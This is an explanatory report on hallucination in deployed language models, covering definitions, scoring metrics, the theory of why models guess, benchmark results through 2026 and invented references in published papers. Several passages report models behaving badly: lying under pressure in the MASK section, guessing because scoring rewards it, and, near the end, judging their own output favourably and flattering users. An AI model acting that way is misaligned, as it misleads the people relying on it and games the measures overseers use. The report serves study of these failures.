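# Hallucination, limited context and tool-use failures in deployed language models, and what fine-tuning on narrow tasks does to them

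## What are chat models asked to do, and what counts as a failure?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train large ones on enormous collections of writing, then train them further so that the continuation reads as a reply to what a person types. People use these chat models to draft letters, write code and look up drug doses, and companies use them in their help desks. Most of this use is zero-shot and open-domain, which means that users can ask about any subject and the model answers without worked examples or training for that specific task.

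Mistakes in this setting can be expensive, mainly because a customer who has to ask about a policy can seldom check the answer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and apply for a bereavement refund afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay, so Moffatt sued and won (University of Sydney, 2026). A support bot at the coding-software company Cursor invented a policy about using the program on more than one machine. The company's co-founder, Michael Truell, confirmed on Reddit that the policy did not exist (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*).

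### One question, from typing to reply

Suppose an airline deploys an assistant in 2026, and a passenger asks it Moffatt's question, whether they can pay the full fare now and claim the bereavement discount after the funeral. In this invented case, the airline requires passengers to apply for the discount before they fly.

Software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. The airline's standing instructions, any earlier messages and descriptions of the available software functions come before the question. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, puts the limit at up to a million tokens, depending on the model. The reply also counts towards the limit, so each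 turn of a conversation fills more of the window.

The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one (the likeliest, or a weighted random draw), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For an input x and a reply y of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

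Nothing in that loop checks the sentence against the airline's rulebook. After "You can apply for the discount", both "before you travel" and "within 90 days of travel" are plausible continuations, and the model chooses between them based only on their probabilities. The method works as well as it does because the probable continuation is usually also the true one.

Some of the information the assistant needs, such as the passenger's booking, isn't in the text. To get it, the model makes a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to run a function and return the result. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes the sequence. The airline's application sends the model the question and a list of tools. The model returns the name of a function and the values to run it with, such as a booking search and a reservation number. The application, not the model,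 runs the code and sends the result back in a second request. The model then produces its answer or another call. One of the guide's example tools issues refunds, so a mistaken call can cost money even when the accompanying text has no errors.

Tests of such assistants therefore measure more than the text they produce. Each task in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, has a database, a set of policy rules and a customer with a goal (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank with roughly 700 interlinked documents that the assistant has to search. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same bank, counts a task as a success only if the database ends up in the right state. The benchmark's main score is stricter because the assistant must solve the task in all k independent trials. An assistant that succeeds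 80% of the time would pass four trials in a row only 41% of the time.

### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

Answering the passenger does not change the model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn input tokens into probabilities. Training determines those numbers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. This stores a lot of information about the world in the weights, quite possibly including several airlines' refund rules, some of them out of date.

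Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as customers' questions and good replies by experienced staff, and trains the model to predict each next token of those replies, as in its earlier training. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need a written reply to copy. The model produces outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing scores better on average than admitting uncertainty, which is part of why models guess.

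Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, it might add the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the context window before the model answers, without changing its weights. The model then has the airline's actual rule as well as the passenger's question. In the simulated bank, the assistant starts with no business rules and must find them by keyword search. *Learning on the Job* argues that most real deployments are like this, because organisations hold internal knowledge that the model's training data never contained. Retrieval is needed even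 more for facts that change daily. The University of Sydney, discussing pricing errors by an assistant at the supermarket chain Woolworths, points out that a model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database.

The same airline could instead train a model on a narrow task, such as sorting each incoming message into one of twelve queues. Each input is one message and each output is one of twelve labels, so the airline can collect a few thousand labelled messages, count the errors and work out what each kind costs. The model may well send the bereavement question to lost luggage, but it cannot invent a refund policy, because no label contains one. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), also reports that hallucination is less frequent where a model selects from a limited set of options.

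This is much of the appeal of narrow systems, but it confuses restricting a model's output with fine-tuning the model. Restricting the output removes some errors with or without fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI's guide describes a strict mode that makes a tool call's arguments fit the required format, though a correctly formatted reservation number can still belong to somebody else.

### Two senses of hallucination

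*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models came to answer questions without a source document, people also began using it for fluent but false statements.

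A reply can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. The same problem would arise if the airline's assistant added that airlines often ask for a death certificate, which is true but isn't supported by the policy page in its context window.

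Hallucination is output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. The definition should include both cases because a deployed system can fail its users in either way.

Liu and colleagues prefer that each test specify what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. A checker then marks each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This approach is useful, but unsupported additions like the death certificate are marked unknown and so don't count as hallucinations, unless the test's designer rules that anything unsupported is false.

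*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the model's own training data. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination by this standard, because it matches what the model learned. The distinction doesn't help a passenger who is given an outdated refund rule, but it might matter to a developer, since an outdated answer calls for fresh documents and an invented one calls for abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or act. However, outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and asks models for checkable citations instead.

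### Slips, lies and admissions of ignorance

Suppose the assistant has the right rule and the right dates but miscounts the days between them. Fan and colleagues would call that a reasoning error, like 1 + 1 = 3, and measure it separately from hallucination. Alansari and Luqman include a wrong sum (5 + 5 × 5 = 50) among their examples of hallucination. Separating reasoning errors from hallucinations seems better, because a missing fact and a bad calculation need different fixes. The separation is not clean, however, because the miscounted deadline reaches the passenger as a false statement, and it may be impossible to tell from the statement alone which step went wrong.

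*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The benchmark compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to mislead. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These opposite trends suggest that lying is a separate failure from ignorance.

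An assistant that replies "I'm not sure, please check with an agent" has not helped, but it has not misled anyone either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word hallucination for confident errors. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined it that way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

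They also split the confident errors by whether any rewording of the question, with no added hints, brings out the right answer. If one does, the fact is somewhere in the weights and a better prompt may be enough. Otherwise, the system probably needs documents or more training. Trying about ten rewordings gave fairly stable labels, although trying more can always turn up one that works.

### What a hallucination rate measures

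Suppose two imaginary models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 340 wrong and abstains on 60. Model B gets 400 right and 120 wrong and abstains on 480.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 34% | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 85% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 36% | 23% |
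| Accuracy on questions attempted | 64% | 77% |
| Everything except right answers, as a share of all questions | 40% | 60% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 26 | 28 |

Several of these are called "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, which gives Model A its rate of 85%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses a similar calculation. Bang and colleagues divide by the number of questions attempted, as does one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026). *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses one minus the probability of a true answer. This last calculation is harmless if a model always answers, but when models can abstain, it makes the cautious Model B look worse.

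An airline planning for complaints needs to know the share of all questions a model gets wrong, to estimate how many of its next thousand customers will leave with false information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports this figure for two of the company's older models on a factual quiz. The o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, because it abstained on about half the questions. Ranking by accuracy alone would favour o4-mini. Accuracy on attempted questions is more useful to a passenger who already has an answer.

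The 85% and 20% figures are useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but they are poor guides to anything else. If Model A learned the answers to the 60 questions on which it abstained, it would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise from 85% to 100%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and a model that abstained on every question would get the best possible rate, 0%.

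Long answers need to be scored claim by claim, because one reply may contain dozens of statements. Fan and colleagues count hallucinated claims as a share of the claims they could check. A claim fails if its cited source does not exist or does not support it. A legal memo with one invented case among twenty checkable claims scores 5%, but a lawyer can't tell much from that score about whether the memo is safe to file.

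Choosing between Models A and B requires deciding how heavily to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses w, and an abstention scores 0. Model A then scores 600 − 340w and Model B scores 400 − 120w, so B is better once w exceeds about 0.91. Jackson and colleagues set w at 1 in their net score, so B comes out slightly ahead in the last row of the table. An airline that has to honour whatever its chatbot makes up would set w much higher, and someone collecting ideas for a short story would set it much lower. Abstentions should also carry a penalty if each one sends a customer to a human agent. If that penalty is 0.25, the break-even value of w rises to about 1.4.

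## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

In the comparison above, Model A guesses on many questions where Model B would abstain. The best-known explanation of why so many models behave like Model A comes from a September 2025 OpenAI preprint by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. They prove a theorem about pretraining, which implies that even a model trained on error-free text will produce some false statements. They also argue that guessing survives later training because developers grade models on tests that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know".

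"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, as its main example. When asked for the date and told to reply only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Judging statements and producing them

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the kind of text a model trains on, and the other half are random plausible errors. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it gives every statement a probability. Anything above a cut-off counts as valid and anything else counts as an error. A model that labels badly must also generate errors, and the theorem gives a minimum for how many:

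err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- E is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and |E| is the number of them.
- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, including honest replies of "I don't know", and |V| is the number of them.
- err is the probability that the model's output is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items the model labels wrongly when the cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid", the authors' name for the test.
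- δ concerns the statements above the cut-off. It is the gap between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the kind of text it trained on.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model labels an error valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates each mislabeled error at least twice as often as the test contains it.

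The model can also wrongly reject true statements. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, about 30% of the model's output still falls below the cut-off. Most of that output must be errors, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The bound is nearly tight for a model that is asked for birthdays missing from its training text and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. A version of the theorem for questions counts the possible replies to each one, which here are two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 errors. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore labels half the test wrongly. δ is zero because no reply has a probability above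 the cut-off. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to correct the error. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster would meet a similarly weak standard if their average forecast chance of rain matched the share of days on which it rained.

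The theorem assumes error-free training text and questions that resemble it. Neither assumption is realistic, but according to the paper, models would probably make even more errors when the assumptions don't hold.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but birthdays don't, so a model can only know a birthday that was in its training data. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays are missing from that data. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large training sample are for people whose birthdays appear only once, then roughly a fifth of future mentions will be for people whose birthdays aren't in the sample at all. A model pretrained on that sample should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

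In the theorem, the errors come from facts that are absent from the training data. Facts that appear there exactly once are used only to estimate how common the absent ones are, so the theorem does not claim that models get wrong whatever appeared once.

The 20% is also approximate. With N training examples, and with sr for the share of them that are one-offs, the bound holds with 99% probability and reads:

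err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question. With δ at zero, the correction terms reduce the guaranteed 20% to about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

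Facts that appear only once in the training text explain only some errors. The names of capital cities appear often, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be at fault in such cases, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as four tokens rather than eight letters. A related reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

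### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

Many errors concern facts that almost certainly appeared in the model's training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not produce. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

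To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage. Two were in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two were in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either storage task, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on all four questions.

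The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could first generate intermediate text ("thinking"). Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. When it answered directly, it recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63% of those from the least-visited.

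Reverse questions were also harder, though usually not when they were multiple choice. The models could often recognise an answer they had failed to produce, which suggests that they had stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked. Thinking also let reasoning models get right 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

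Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring, because passing either of two tasks is easier than passing all four. About a hundred words of context may also help a model infer a fact it never stored. But these problems don't explain why rare facts and reverse questions are so much harder to recall, and I would not expect them to account for a 30-point gap.

The theorem and the recall study mostly concern different facts. A model's weights may never store a birthday that appears in one obituary, but they usually store a fact from Wikipedia. A model could still abstain in both cases, but the 13 models seldom did. Fewer than 5% of their responses were partly right, unattempted or impossible to grade, although the instruction to give only a short answer may have discouraged abstention.

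### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the answer. According to the second half of the OpenAI argument, this happens less than it might because of how answers are scored. When the scoring penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves the expected score.

The OpenAI preprint examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a wrong fix and an admission of failure score the same. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some factual errors may earn 5 or 6.

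Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Human feedback may add to the pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and the reward that developers build from their ratings favors such answers too.

This half of the argument has less support than the theorem. Proving that guessing maximises a test score is simple, but showing how far test scores shape what models do is much harder. Vempala described the OpenAI work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". A direct check would train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version guesses.

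### Stating the price of a mistake

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions give a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is above t.

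At a confidence target of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. If a model's confidence in an answer is 60%, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the expected score is +0.6 and the model should guess.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
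|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Stating the penalty would let one model serve both the airline and the short-story writer, provided it can adjust to the stakes. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes adding the penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

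### What the *Nature* version adds

Kalai and colleagues kept the same theorem in the *Nature* version and added an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. They tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

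The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removes 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 right ones. Most users would probably welcome that, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would see a worse model.

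The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's net score (right minus wrong answers, as a share of all questions) from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised all four models' scores further. The check also helped slightly when there was no penalty, but for that case the researchers had changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

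When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. Stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough.

A second comparison suggests that a model's abstentions can hide what it knows. Under ordinary instructions, o4-mini was again more accurate than a newer, more cautious model, GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of answers right to 16.0%. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

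Kalai and colleagues concede that a test that states a confidence threshold is somewhat artificial, because users rarely state one. But a company can put one in its standing instructions. A threshold is still necessary when a model can search. Search supplies many missing facts, but when it finds nothing useful, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

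A penalty only helps if the model can tell its weak answers from its strong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can do this well enough to eliminate errors. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

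A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. For every thousand questions, that means withholding 390 of 750 right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers discarded is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

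The *Nature* experiment is more encouraging in one respect, since Gemini 3 Pro lost two thirds of its wrong answers and only about a seventh of its right ones. But about 13% of the answers it still gave were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's. Better incentives can get developers to use whatever signal a model has of whether its answer is right, but reducing errors much further would take a better signal or more knowledge.

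Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt in their answers, rather than either answering flatly or declining to answer. The wording should match the model's internal confidence, so that it says "I'm not sure" when its answer would probably change if it were asked again. This looks more achievable than knowing which answers are true, because it depends only on the model's own state. Some of the improvement comes from no longer counting hedged errors as hallucinations. Those errors can still mislead people, such as a passenger who buys a ticket after being wrongly told they can "probably" claim the discount later.

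Some object that users dislike hedging, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. Another objection is that models may contain a usable representation of truth that researchers have not yet learned to read. Yona and colleagues support the search for one but doubt that it would cover the whole range of obscure facts, because methods that detect truth in one setting have generalised poorly to others. The recall results give this second objection some support because they show that models store more than their answers reveal, but they don't establish that a model can detect when its recall has failed.

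### Is hallucination provably unavoidable?

Several papers have claimed that hallucination is unavoidable, including *Hallucination is inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Their proofs establish different results, and none shows that every useful system must state falsehoods.

The bound for pretrained models depends on δ being small. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows for this because, if people normally answer the question with a date, such a model has a δ of 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. A less extreme example from the OpenAI preprint is a program with a database of answers and a calculator that abstains on everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. According to the preprint, hallucinations are therefore inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining.

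A chatbot that answers only a fixed list of questions can avoid hallucinating, which refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate. But few people would want such a chatbot, and it doesn't show how much a system can answer without hallucinating. Yona and colleagues cite a proof by Kalavasis and others that, in a formal setting, pushing errors below a certain level drastically reduces the variety of a model's output.

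Xu and colleagues' argument comes from the theory of computation and applies to any computer program. No program can correctly answer, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that must reply yes or no to all such questions will therefore get some wrong. Imamura (2026) examines how much of this result still holds when the system may abstain, in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*.

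In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. Imamura shows, from a classical result, that no program that always replies can say yes to every statement with a proof and no to every statement with a disproof, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program could search for a proof or disproof, but the search never ends when neither exists, and no general rule determines when to give up. A program that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that do have a proof or disproof.

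So a model that can abstain can avoid these errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. Imamura adds that the result does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate, and that the obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone. An airline's refund rules are a finite list, so this theorem does not explain why a chatbot would invent one.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is another reply to the computability argument. Even if a system must fail on some of infinitely many possible inputs, users may almost never type those inputs. The paper proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination negligible. This is compatible with the bound for one-off facts, which shrinks as fewer facts appear only once. But the proof shows only that such data and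 an algorithm exist, not that anyone could realistically assemble them, and the data may never be available for facts such as private individuals' birthdays.

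## How often do current models make things up?

None of these theorems gives an error rate for a deployed model, so researchers measure it by asking questions and checking the answers. The rate depends heavily on what the model is asked. The best model of December 2026 gets about one in eight hard factual questions wrong when answering from memory. But when two Stanford researchers asked recent models for short literature reviews, the models rarely invented a source.

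### Hard questions answered from memory

Jackson and colleagues used a language model to generate the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

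Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December 2026 table from Artificial Analysis on both accuracy and net score. At its highest effort setting, it got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong. It abstained or was only partly right on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%.

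Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gets at most 4 questions in a hundred wrong. But it also gets fewer right than Claude. Its net score is outside the top three, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because with so few wrong answers a higher accuracy would have put it there. An airline's help desk would probably do better with Gemini, while someone who can check the answers might prefer Claude.

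Models have improved quickly on this test. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models got more questions right than wrong. By September 2026, their table showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the original version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, with 67% right, which implies about 24% wrong. Within three months, its successor halved the share of wrong answers on a harder set of questions.

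Hallucination rates differed widely among the models of mid-2026. In April, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, for Grok 4.20. By September, the lowest was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model at the time, had a rate of about 73%.

Some of the questions are public, so developers could train their models on the answers. There is little sign that this has inflated the scores. Across 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1, the average net score on public questions was 0.2 points lower than on private ones.

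### Answers with citations, over several turns

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, imitates conversations in which people usually want a source and often have further questions. It starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. An automated judge then searches the web for the sources that the tested model cited and reads them.

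The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hallucinating about 30% of the time with web search and about 60% without. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated 38.2% of the time with search. These figures are shares of checkable claims, so they aren't comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates.

Search halved Claude's errors but still left many. Both models date from late 2025. Their successors do much better on AA-Omniscience, so the newest models would probably do better here too.

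### How long do published findings stay true?

Hallucination rates go out of date quickly, and Queen and Zou (2026) tried to measure how quickly in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size, and some had openly available weights.

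In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated citations, though some still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the best current models' rate of fabrication as at or close to zero.

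To compare such different findings, Queen and Zou express each result as a relative effect, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. They plot these values against the models' release dates, fit a trend line and take its value at 30 September 2026. They class a finding as expired if that value is 0.2 or less.

For example, if the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%, a fifth of 55%, even if a few models still invented half their references. "Expired" therefore means that a failure has largely faded across recent models, and a company choosing a particular model still has to test that model.

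By this rule, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) have expired. Besides fabricated citations, they include miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in unusual number bases and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Another 17 findings (34%) have weakened, eight (16%) persist and three (6%) have strengthened. Most of the 50 had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

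The findings that have weakened but not disappeared matter more for hallucination. They include the reversal curse (the trouble with reversed questions seen in the Wikipedia recall experiments), invented software package names, and false statements about niche subjects, where the theory would predict errors to remain.

The three findings that have strengthened concern preferences more than knowledge. When judging, models favour their own output more than before, and they tailor their praise more to what the user seems to like. They have also become worse at producing evenly distributed random numbers.

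Most failures probably get fixed more slowly than these widely cited ones, which developers know about and can train against. An obscure weakness in, say, Portuguese tax questions may last much longer. The re-run of Walters and Wilder's test also covers only one task, so a model that no longer invents references in a short literature review might still do so at the end of a long legal brief.

### Invented references in published papers

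Some model errors get past users and end up in real documents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025.

Their program looks up the title of each reference in an index built from two scholarly databases and finds 95.1% of them. A language model then removes references to non-academic sources and repairs badly extracted titles, which leaves 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the program searches Google Scholar for those.

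Some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, so Zhao and colleagues don't label any single reference as invented. They use the unmatched share from before ChatGPT, which was fairly stable until late 2022, as a baseline for ordinary errors, and attribute the rise above it to language models.

| Collection | Contents | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
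|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Preprints are papers that researchers post before peer review. The annual total assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August estimate comes from articles in PubMed Central, which have already passed peer review.

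Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. Invented references are more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. They are also more common in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that language models caused the rise.

Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85% of the hallucinated references remained.

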